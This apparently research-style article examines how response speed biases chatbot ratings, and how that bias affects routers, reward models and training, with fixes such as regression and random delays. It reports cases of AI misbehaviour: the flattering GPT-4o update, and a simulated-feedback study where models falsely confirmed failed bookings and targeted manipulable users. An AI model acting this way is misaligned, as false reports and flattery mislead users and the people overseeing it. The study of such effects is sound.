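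Another test used 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. The stronger model resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time when it saw the feedback and 70% when it did not. The weaker model did so 53% and 26% of the time, respectively. These percentages are approximate because an AI judge assessed whether each complaint was resolved, and its verdicts on real cases agreed only weakly with those of human annotators.

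In a second test, an AI judge chose which of two revisions was better overall. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. The judge seemed to reward better style and overlook the correction. It also did worse on errors that a model could not fix without help, which suggests that AI judges miss some of the same errors as the models they assess.

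The two papers conflict more in their explanations than in their results. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Liu, Zhang and Choi found that a reward model ranked answers rewritten without feedback above those rewritten with it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same in most of their settings, but they also checked whether the specific fault was gone. Feedback can help to fix a particular fault and still be a poor basis for training if much of it doesn't apply to other people. In their study, an AI filter classified only 48% of the real feedback as applicable to others. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has expressed a preference, and the first recipe was not wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only revisions of single answers. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but have not shown that it does.

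The experiment with planted errors gives one reason to think thumbs ratings can be useful. When told only that an answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, the stronger model fixed 3 percentage points more errors than it did without feedback, and the weaker model fixed 10 points more. But this feedback was always true, because the researchers had planted the errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often users notice errors in the first place.

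### The errors users catch and the errors they miss

Users catch many errors. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of respondents said they had received false or inaccurate answers from a chatbot in the past 30 days. This figure excludes errors they missed.

Whether users' ratings track correctness depends most obviously on how well they know the subject. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar topics. One looked for strange phrasing, which fails when the error is fluently written. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user with expert knowledge of Italian comics who questioned a model until it made something up.

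The same paper reports a small fact-check of real conversations. Of 12 answers that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book title attributed to a real author. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a reader without specialist knowledge would have to look up claims like these to find the errors.

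Some errors become obvious when people use the answer, as when a programmer runs the code and it fails. Ratings should therefore track correctness best where users know the subject or can test the answer immediately. They should track it worst for plausible but false claims, small numerical errors, and advice whose results take weeks to appear.

### Speed compared with other influences

The table compares several influences on one scale. The figures for compar:IA are actual vote shares, and the others are calculated from ratings with the formula above. A figure of 50% means the difference has no effect.

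| Difference between two answers | Judgment | Chance that the first does better |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong, before people learn which | Accuracy rating | 55% |
| Correct or wrong, after people learn which | Trust rating | 91% |
| High or low confidence sign | Accuracy rating | 55% |
| Twice as long or normal length | compar:IA vote | 60% |
| Same text, streamed or almost instant | compar:IA vote | About 75% |
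| Finished in half the time or normal time | compar:IA vote | 52% (49% to 55%) |

The rows are only roughly comparable. In the first three, each person saw and rated only one answer, so differences between people's standards make any effect look smaller. In the other rows, each person compared two answers. The figure for length is also a correlation, so it may partly reflect better content.

An ordinary difference in speed looks like one of the weaker influences on ratings. But if the true effect is near the top of its range, it is about as large as the effect of correctness on people who don't know the right answer. Speed could then decide some votes between a right answer and a wrong one, mainly because few voters can recognize the error. On the same questions, a wrong answer would probably gain more from being longer than from arriving sooner. Once people know which answer is right, correctness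 affects their votes more than anything else in the table.

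## What a system learns from ratings affected by speed

Speed can bias a rating only if the rater has waited for the answer, and the paid annotators who supply much of the training data for reward models usually haven't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the standard process, in which an annotator compares two outputs for the same prompt and records which is better. If both outputs are finished before the annotator sees them, the choice can't reflect how long they took to generate.

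Live feedback, by contrast, comes from people who have just waited for the answer, such as ChatGPT users who click thumbs up or down and visitors who vote on compar:IA. Compar:IA publishes its votes partly so that developers can train models on them. Termignon and colleagues describe the influence of response time on these votes as noise that makes each vote less reliable.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, writing about annotators under stress, point out that influences that vary independently from one rating to the next tend to average out as data accumulate, while those that consistently push ratings in the same direction do not. Delays on a busy server are mostly noise that averages out, because they affect different models on different days. But a reasoning model is slow in almost every comparison, so collecting more votes would make its score more precise without removing the bias against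 it.

### Routers and tests between models

Routers are the most exposed, along with any test in which a company picks a model by its ratings. Take an invented example in which a fast model is right 70% of the time and a slow one 85%. When users rate an answer, they give it a thumbs-up with probability 0.50, plus 0.30 if it is right and minus 0.10 if it was slow. The models' average ratings are

fast: 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.71

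slow: 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.655

A router that follows the ratings sends every question to the fast model, and users get twice as many wrong answers as they would from the slow one.

More generally, let b be the reward for a right answer, s the penalty for a slow one and g the gap in accuracy. The slow model leads by bg − s, so the choice flips when

s > b × g

In the example, b × g is 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.045, so the more accurate model would stay ahead with a speed penalty of 4 percentage points but not 5. If users instead gave slow answers a bonus of 5 points because they seemed to take effort, the router would choose a slow model even if it was right up to 17 points less often than the fast one.

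The closest real measurement of s comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that the share of thumbs-up among rated answers on compar:IA fell by 1.6 points each time the response took about 2.7 times as long (one log unit). If that rate held for any difference in response time, a penalty of 4.5 points would require 2.8 log units, so the slow model would have to take about 17 times as long as the fast one. Some models differ by that much, and GPT-6 Astra takes more than 60 times as long to begin its answer at its highest effort level as at its lowest.

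But extending the estimate that far is risky. Slowness on compar:IA had a standard deviation of 0.65 log units, so most answers took between half and twice the usual time for their model and length. The estimate compares slower and faster answers from the same model, which is little evidence of how people react to a different, much slower model. It is also a raw association, because Chen and colleagues don't report a version based on server load for this outcome. The effect may not be linear either, since visitors' willingness to ask a second question hardly changed until the waits became very long.

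The reward for a right answer is just as uncertain, because it depends on how many users notice errors. Suppose users who notice an error are 30 points less likely to give a thumbs-up, while everyone else rates right and wrong answers alike. The table keeps the 15-point accuracy gap and uses the compar:IA estimate for the last column.

| Users who notice errors | Speed penalty that flips the choice | How much longer the slow model must take |
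|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 points | 17 times as long |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 4 times |
| 10% | 0.45 points | 1.3 times |
| 4% | 0.18 points | 1.1 times |

The last row uses the crude estimate from the experiment by Warren and colleagues. In the bottom two rows, the speed penalty and the reward for accuracy are both tiny, so length or formatting could determine the choice as easily as speed.

A good router can reduce the harm by choosing a model for each question. On easy questions both models are usually right, so using the fast one does no harm. On hard questions the accuracy gap may be large enough to outweigh the rating penalty for slowness. If the fast model is right 30% of the time and the slow one 70%, their ratings in the example are 0.59 and 0.61, and the router correctly picks the slow one. It errs when the slow model is moderately better, or when it is much better but few users can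 tell.

A router that has made such an error may have trouble correcting it. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) describes a router designed to keep costs low while satisfying users often enough. After each answer, the router learns only whether the user was satisfied with the model it chose. With a satisfaction target of 70%, such a router would classify the fast model in the example as acceptable and the slower, more accurate model as unacceptable. It would then use the slower model less, and so collect fewer of the ratings that might change that classification.

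A separate measure of correctness helps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the company trained its router on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness. A long wait could affect the first two but not the third. In the invented example, suppose the router adds w times each model's accuracy to its thumbs-up rate. The slow model wins if

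0.655 + 0.85w > 0.71 + 0.70w

which requires w to be at least 0.37. Correctness therefore needs only a little over a third of the weight of the ratings to reverse the mistake. OpenAI has not published the weights it used for the router, which it withdrew from free users in December 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether speed influenced its choices.

A company can also deliberately build a preference for speed into a router. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes a router based on more than five million votes from the comparison site. One version scored 1500. Another, which took response time into account, scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. With a 5-point gap, the higher-scoring version would win about 50.7% of votes between the two, so the faster one was almost as popular. Arena made the faster type the default for ordinary chat. Votes alone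 can't show how much accuracy was lost in the change, but Arena also says that Max performed about as well as leading models on standard benchmarks without being optimized for them.

### Reward models that receive only the text

A reward model usually receives the text of a conversation but not how long each response took, so it can't learn to penalize slow responses directly. It can still learn to penalize features of the text that tend to accompany them.

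The Bradley–Terry model shows how. To allow for response time, add a term to the difference in quality between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[(qA − qB) − k(tA − tB)]))

Here t is the logarithm of response time and k is the strength of the speed bias. If k is zero, response time does not affect votes, and if k is negative, voters favour slower answers.

The style adjustment in Scale AI's rankings includes a term of this kind, with a negative k. The company suspects that users unconsciously take a wait as a sign of deeper thinking, but warns that some factor missing from the equation could be responsible. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Arena also adjusts its scores for style, but the first version of its method covered only length and formatting.

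Now suppose the time term is left out, as it must be when the data contain only text. Response time depends partly on the text, because long answers take longer to write and so do answers that show their checking:

t = h × length + m × checking + other causes

Substituting this into the first equation shows that the speed bias lowers the weight on length by k × h and the weight on checking by k × m. The other causes of response time, such as server load, become noise if they are unrelated to what the answer says.

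Speed bias probably has a modest effect on how strongly a reward model favors long answers. In the WildChat logs of ChatGPT use, response time rose by 0.61 log units for each log unit of length. On compar:IA, the estimated vote penalty based on server load is 2.9 points per log unit of slowness, though this is not clearly different from zero. Multiplying the two gives a penalty of about 1.8 points for an answer one log unit longer, or 2.7 times as long. Answers that much longer than their rivals won 13.9 points more often, even with the extra time they took. Speed bias would therefore weaken the model's preference for long answers by roughly a tenth, partly offsetting what is often a bias itself.

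Checking is more worrying because it can correlate with accuracy. Suppose the two models from the router example each write half the answers in a training set. A visible check, such as counting the days month by month, appears in 80% of the slow model's answers and 10% of the fast model's. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each model is equally accurate with and without a check.

| Answers in the training set | Share that are right | Thumbs-up |
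|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100% | 75% |
| Wrong answers | 0% | 47% |
| Answers with a visible check | 83% | 66% |
| Answers without one | 73% | 70% |

The ratings that sent the router to the wrong model may do little harm to a reward model that can recognize a right answer. Right answers lead by 28 points, instead of the 30 they would have without the speed bias, because more of them came from the slow model. But a reward model that can't tell right from wrong and relies on visible checks learns to give lower scores to answers that are right more often.

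Many reasoning models check their work in hidden reasoning. A reward model that never receives this reasoning can penalize it only through signs of it in the final answer, such as a caveat or an extra case.

More data may not separate the effect of speed from the effects of features that go with it. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain that when two features always occur together, no amount of data can show which one people are responding to, and that even a strong correlation makes this much harder to determine. They add that live feedback has its own problem because users rate answers to questions they wrote themselves. In their example, medical experts ask specialized questions, get technical answers and also happen to like technical detail. Similarly, if people in a rush write short questions and prefer quick answers, a reward model might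 learn that short questions call for brief, unchecked answers, even when the user isn't in a hurry.

Small biases can also grow. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines four reward models trained on the same public dataset, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* warns that such models may turn faint patterns in human choices into stronger preferences. Training an AI model against the reward can then strengthen them again. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized form of this training, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

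old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. They prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives to a prompt, it is positively correlated with exp(β × reward). Their subject is sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any trait.

In the example, a slight penalty can cause a large change in behaviour. Visible checks start out in 45% of answers and lower the chance of a thumbs-up from 70% to 66%, a drop of 0.18 on the log-odds scale that reward models commonly use. If nothing else affects the reward, checks fall to 41% of answers when β is 1 and to 12% when β is 10. A model that already checked every time would not change, because this kind of training can only change how often the model gives answers it already sometimes gives.

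### What training on live feedback has done

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Meta used hearts, a reaction people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies, in training. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely associated with users still being active a week or two later.

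A reward model learned to predict hearts from the text of the conversation. The team combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, then trained three versions of a Llama model, giving the hearts model no weight, a moderate weight or a heavy weight. They tested each version with real users on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
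|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| Moderate | +10% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Heavy | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of a reward model rewarding the wrong thing. Users often left a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained version sometimes said "bye" repeatedly to someone who was still typing. The word had only appeared alongside what users liked, just as a visible check can appear alongside a wait they dislike.

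Han and colleagues did not study speed. Speed would most obviously affect training through reply length, but they made sure that the reward model's scores had little correlation with length, and the length of replies changed by no more than 2%. They also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, which is the weakness that makes a speed bias harmful in the invented example. The fall in helpfulness does not prove that accuracy fell, though, because the helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on annotators' preferences.

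In another experiment relevant to thumbs ratings, they used annotators' data and found that a reward model trained on single rated answers predicted preferences only about 3% less accurately than one trained on pairs. But they had created the single ratings by splitting up existing pairs, so good and bad answers came from equally hard questions. In live use, slow answers tend to follow hard questions, so a reward model trained on single ratings could confuse the effects of difficulty, delay and quality.

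In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and it began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would heavily weight long-term satisfaction.

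The update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they rely on much the same feedback as the training and can share its biases. A model that had learned to skip its checks might do well in a trial for the same reason it did well in training. However, OpenAI also tests mathematics and coding before a release, so it would have a better chance of catching a general loss of accuracy than it had of catching sycophancy, for which it had no equivalent test at the time.

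In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This false confirmation resembles a fast wrong answer in that the user rates it before discovering the problem.

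The simulations also show that an average can be misleading. When only 2% of users could be won over by harmful advice, the model learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else. Similarly, the average speed bias could be close to zero even if a small group of users were very impatient. A model that could identify them from their messages might learn to hurry its answers only for them. The simulated users were much more predictable than real people, so a model trained on real ratings might not learn such a pattern as readily.

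No published study appears to have trained a router or reward model on ratings affected by speed and then measured whether its answers became less accurate. The claim that they would is an inference from the equations and from what models have learned from other flaws in live feedback.

Researchers could test this with existing data, because compar:IA publishes response times along with its votes. They could train one reward model on a sample of all the votes, and another on an equally large sample of votes between answers that took about the same time. Each model would then choose among several answers to questions with known solutions. If speed bias matters, the first model should choose wrong answers more often.

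## Whether ratings should be corrected for speed, and how

Whether a company should remove the effect of speed from its ratings depends on what it wants them to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that delivery distorts a ranking meant to measure the quality of the text models write, but belongs in one meant to measure the service people receive.

### Text or service

One argument for rating only the text is that a model has no fixed speed. The same model answers faster on better hardware or when fewer people are using it. A developer who downloads its weights will run it on different machines, so delays on a comparison site's servers don't show how fast it will be for that developer. Another argument is that training on the ratings changes what a model writes but can't speed up a slow server.

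The case for rating the service, including its speed, is that users have to wait for the answer. Someone on the phone to a customer may have no use for an excellent answer that takes three minutes. A ranking that ignored time would also reward developers for letting their models reason for as long as possible, even when the extra minutes improved the answer only slightly.

A single score that mixes speed and accuracy is a poor guide to either. Suppose two chatbots each get a thumbs-up on 70% of their rated answers. One is slow and right 90% of the time, while the other is fast and right 75% of the time. A hospital would presumably want the first and a video game company might want the second, but they can't tell from the score which is which. If one chatbot's score later drops to 67%, its developers can't tell whether to fix the servers or the model.

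The mixed score also weighs speed against correctness at an arbitrary rate. All users experience the wait but many miss the errors, so speed can count for more than they would want if they knew which answers were wrong. Blind votes don't measure the whole service either, because they don't capture the burden of waiting when both answers are slow. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting continuation next to votes. Separate figures for quality and speed would serve both purposes, but it is hard to get a quality figure that speed has not affected.

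### Delivering every answer in the same way

A comparison site can remove differences in delivery speed before anyone votes. Copilot Arena does this by waiting until both suggestions are ready before showing either one. A chatbot site could do the same, or it could stream both answers at the same pace.

To stream two answers at the same pace, a site has to hold some text back. Suppose it displays 50 tokens a second, but one model writes its 500-token answer at only 25 a second. The model needs 20 seconds to write the answer and the display needs 10, so the site must wait 10 seconds after the first token before displaying anything, or it will run out of text. It then has to hold back the other answer for just as long.

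Holding back the faster answer until the slower one starts stops voters from favouring the faster model, but they now wait for the slower one every time. If one model starts after 5 seconds and the other after 60, the voter sees nothing for a minute. Some will leave without voting. Longer answers still finish later.

Equalizing response times suits comparison sites much better than ordinary products, because a chatbot that gives one answer at a time could equalize them only by making every answer as slow as the slowest.

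### Adjusting ratings afterwards

If answers have already reached users at different speeds, an analyst can check whether the ratings vary with response time. *MemUse* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember from earlier conversations, did this to check that speed had not hidden a difference between versions of its chatbot. It measured each rating relative to the same user's other ratings, so that generous and harsh raters would not distort the result. Across 1,270 sessions with 29 users, the correlation between the rating and the average response time was −0.035, which was not statistically significant. The correlation with the slowest response time in a session was even weaker, at −0.012.

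This check is easy to run, but it is a raw correlation, so a confounder could hide a real effect. Very long waits were also rare in the study.

A regression can adjust for several influences at once. Arena introduced one in 2024, when GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model, written here in log-odds:

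log-odds that A beats B = (qA − qB) + c × (length difference) + similar terms for headers, bold text and lists

Arena divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as about 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The regression then finds the scores and style coefficients that together fit the votes best. Each score estimates how often a model would win if its answers had the same length and formatting as its rivals'.

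Length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose substantially.

Response time can go into the same equation, as it does in Scale AI's rankings. But the regression cannot separate speed from quality if each model's response time never varies. Suppose a strong, slow model always takes 2.7 times as long as a weaker, fast one and wins 60% of the votes between them, which is a log-odds of 0.41. The table gives three explanations for this result.

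| Effect of the longer wait | Quality advantage of the slow model | Predicted share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 (voters dislike waiting) | 0.61 | 60% |
| 0 (voters ignore it) | 0.41 | 60% |
| +0.20 (voters like waiting) | 0.21 | 60% |

All three fit the votes perfectly, so collecting more votes would not help choose between them. Adding more models doesn't help either, because the regression can offset any change in the time coefficient by changing every model's score. If all the slow models are also strong, a wrong guess about the effect of waiting moves all the best models up or down together.

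The regression relies on the same model being faster at some times than at others. But a model may take longer than usual because it is reasoning more, which can also improve its answer. The regression would then count the improvement as a voter preference for waiting, and lower the scores of slow models to compensate.

Scale AI's adjustment for loading time could be removing some real differences in quality on difficult prompts. When Claude models with extended thinking competed against the same models without it, thinking helped on difficult prompts and made little difference on easier ones. Arena warns of a similar problem with adjusting for length, because a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

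An adjusted ranking can look more plausible without being more accurate. In July 2026, compar:IA's adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues compared compar:IA rankings with benchmark results to test whether such adjustments bring rankings closer to models' actual abilities. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the unadjusted ranking correlated with the index at 0.72. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and to 0.64 after further adjustment for length and language.

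These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the index did not cover GPT-5.3 or that version of Mistral Medium. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the adjustments helped. Zilinskas and colleagues advise sites to publish both rankings and state what the adjustment removes. Doing so seems even more important for response time, because studies disagree about whether voters rate slower answers higher or lower.

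### Random delays

Random delays avoid the regression's main problem. If a site adds 5 seconds to one answer in a randomly chosen 2% of comparisons, the delay is unrelated to the model, the question or the text. The site can then measure how many votes an answer loses because of the delay and use that figure in the regression, instead of inferring the effect from natural variation.

The measured effect applies only to delays like the one tested. Five extra seconds before the first word may affect ratings differently from a slower writing pace or two minutes of visible reasoning. The delays also inconvenience real users, which limits how long the delays can be and how many people can receive them.

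A company usually tests a product change by giving some users the old version and others the new one. If the new version is also faster or slower, the test mixes the effect of its content with the effect of its speed. Intercom's delay experiments led Tabacof to recommend adding a third group to ordinary product tests, which can separate the two effects.

| Group | Conversations with a positive rating |
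|---|---|
| Control (the old version) | 40.0% |
| New version, 5 seconds faster | 39.4% |
| New version, delayed to match the control | 40.5% |

The control and the delayed new version respond at the same speed, so the 0.5-point difference between them comes from the new version's better content. The two groups with the new version get the same content, so the 1.1-point difference between them comes from speed. A test with only the first two groups would show a 0.6-point loss, and the company would probably reject the new version despite its better content.

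Tabacof believes that Intercom made a similar mistake. Its biggest reduction in Fin's response time took several attempts, because early versions made the agent's results worse. The team first blamed the prompt, but later concluded that the extra speed had caused some of the harm and that they had underestimated the new version.

If the new version is slower, the company can't speed it up to match the control, so it has to delay the control. Tabacof suggests the easier alternative of subtracting the gain that earlier experiments found for a delay of that length. This works only if users still react to delays as they did then.

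A delayed control could also help explain why GPT-5 ranked lower on Scale AI's comparison site when it used more reasoning effort. Scale AI could hold back some low-effort answers until a high-effort answer would normally have arrived. If the delayed answers were rated as poorly as the high-effort ones, the wait would be the likely cause. If they were rated as well as ordinary low-effort answers, people probably disliked what the model wrote after more reasoning.

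A delay added to the new version has to match the old version's response times on both easy and hard questions, not just on average. Suppose the new version saves 10 seconds on hard questions and nothing on easy ones. A flat 5-second delay would make it 5 seconds slower than the old version on easy questions and leave it 5 seconds faster on hard ones. The wait for the first word and the writing pace each need to match as well.

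Even with a perfect test, which version to release depends on what the company cares about. A company that cared only about ratings would choose the delayed version, which is rated 40.5%. One that cared about service might accept a rating of 39.4% and release the fast version, which gives people better answers 5 seconds sooner.

Effects this small take a lot of data to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in a rate p, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

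n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

On compar:IA, about 6% of answers get a thumbs-up. Detecting a change of 0.2 percentage points in that rate would take 16 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.002², or about 226,000 answers per group. If only 0.6% of answers got a thumbs-up and the change shrank in proportion, each group would need about 2.4 million. In the three-group example, detecting the 0.5-point gain in content would take about 154,000 conversations per group. The company behind a popular chatbot could collect that many quickly, but many smaller companies could not.

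### Checking a random sample of answers

Correcting ratings for speed does not make them accurate, because users still miss errors. A company can measure correctness directly by having experts check a random sample of answers, including some that nobody rated. The experts should see only the finished text, so that the wait cannot influence them.

Large differences in accuracy take few checks to find. By the same formula, checking about 125 answers from each model in the earlier router example would probably reveal the gap between 70% and 85% accuracy. The checks would also show how often users gave a thumbs-up to a wrong answer, and whether they did so more often when that answer came quickly.

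Detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy between two models that are right about 80% of the time takes roughly 6,400 answers from each. If an expert spends ten minutes checking each answer, checking both sets takes more than 2,100 hours. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the number of answers needed, and AI judges could check some of them. But both AI judges and experts make mistakes, and a request for a poem or a birthday message has no correct answer to check against.

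### Asking again later

Users can judge some answers better once they have acted on them. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people's trust depended heavily on correctness once they had learned the truth. A company could therefore ask a random sample of users, days or weeks later, whether an answer turned out to be right. By then they will probably have forgotten whether the answer took 3 seconds or 10.

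Asking users later how an answer turned out would work well for code, travel plans and repairs, where the result soon becomes obvious, but badly for answers that leave users with false beliefs that nothing in their lives contradicts. Few people may reply, and those harmed by a mistake may be more likely to do so. If the outcome takes a long time to appear, the company may have replaced the model before the replies arrive.

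For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed the feedback tools in 32 AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. Many did not let users edit or withdraw a rating. The researchers recommend letting users withdraw a rating for at least 5 to 10 seconds, which gives them time to undo a mistaken click but rarely enough to discover an error in the answer.

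### Asking about speed and correctness separately

A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user disliked the answer or the wait. Users may not agree on what they are rating, either. Frik and colleagues asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with one of the site's AI features, such as an inaccurate or offensive answer, and to report it with a prototype feedback tool. Even when the feature had produced only one item, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the whole feature. Someone who thinks they are rating the whole feature has good reason to consider its speed.

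Frik and colleagues recommend telling users what the rating is about, letting them choose one or more of six to eight optional reasons, and providing a comment box. Most participants liked having reasons to choose from, and some thought they would help feedback reach the right people. For complex features, the researchers suggest separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each part of the output, although some of the 24 eBay specialists who evaluated existing tools worried that this would confuse people.

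The same approach could separate speed from content. A company could send "too slow" complaints to the engineers who run its servers and use "inaccurate" ones to improve the model. It would probably have to add the "too slow" option itself. The guidelines by Frik and colleagues list time savings under positive feedback, but under negative feedback they list accuracy, relevance, bias and safety, technical failures, and legal or privacy concerns.

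More specific feedback may be more useful. Frik and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which chatbots learned more from feedback on particular parts of the system than from feedback on the overall answer. But the study by Frik and colleagues tested whether people could use the tool, not whether the reasons they chose were accurate.

Asking users to pick reasons from a list would also miss part of any speed bias, because existing tools ask for details about negative ratings much more often than about positive ones. A user who gives a thumbs-up because an answer was quick usually has no way to say so. Making the questions compulsory could reduce the number of ratings, since Frik and colleagues warn that people who don't want to give details may leave without submitting even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

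A harder problem is that people may not know why they dislike an answer. On compar:IA, voters were more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared almost instantly. A company that sorted feedback by these labels would have mistaken an effect of speed for a fault in the text. Participants in QoNext were better at telling the two apart, but they had to score content and responsiveness separately for every answer.

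A company could test how well its own users separate correctness from speed. It would randomly delay some of the answers a small group receives and ask the group to rate correctness and speed separately. If the delay lowered only the speed ratings, the company could be more confident in the correctness ratings. If it lowered both, asking separately would not have removed the speed bias.
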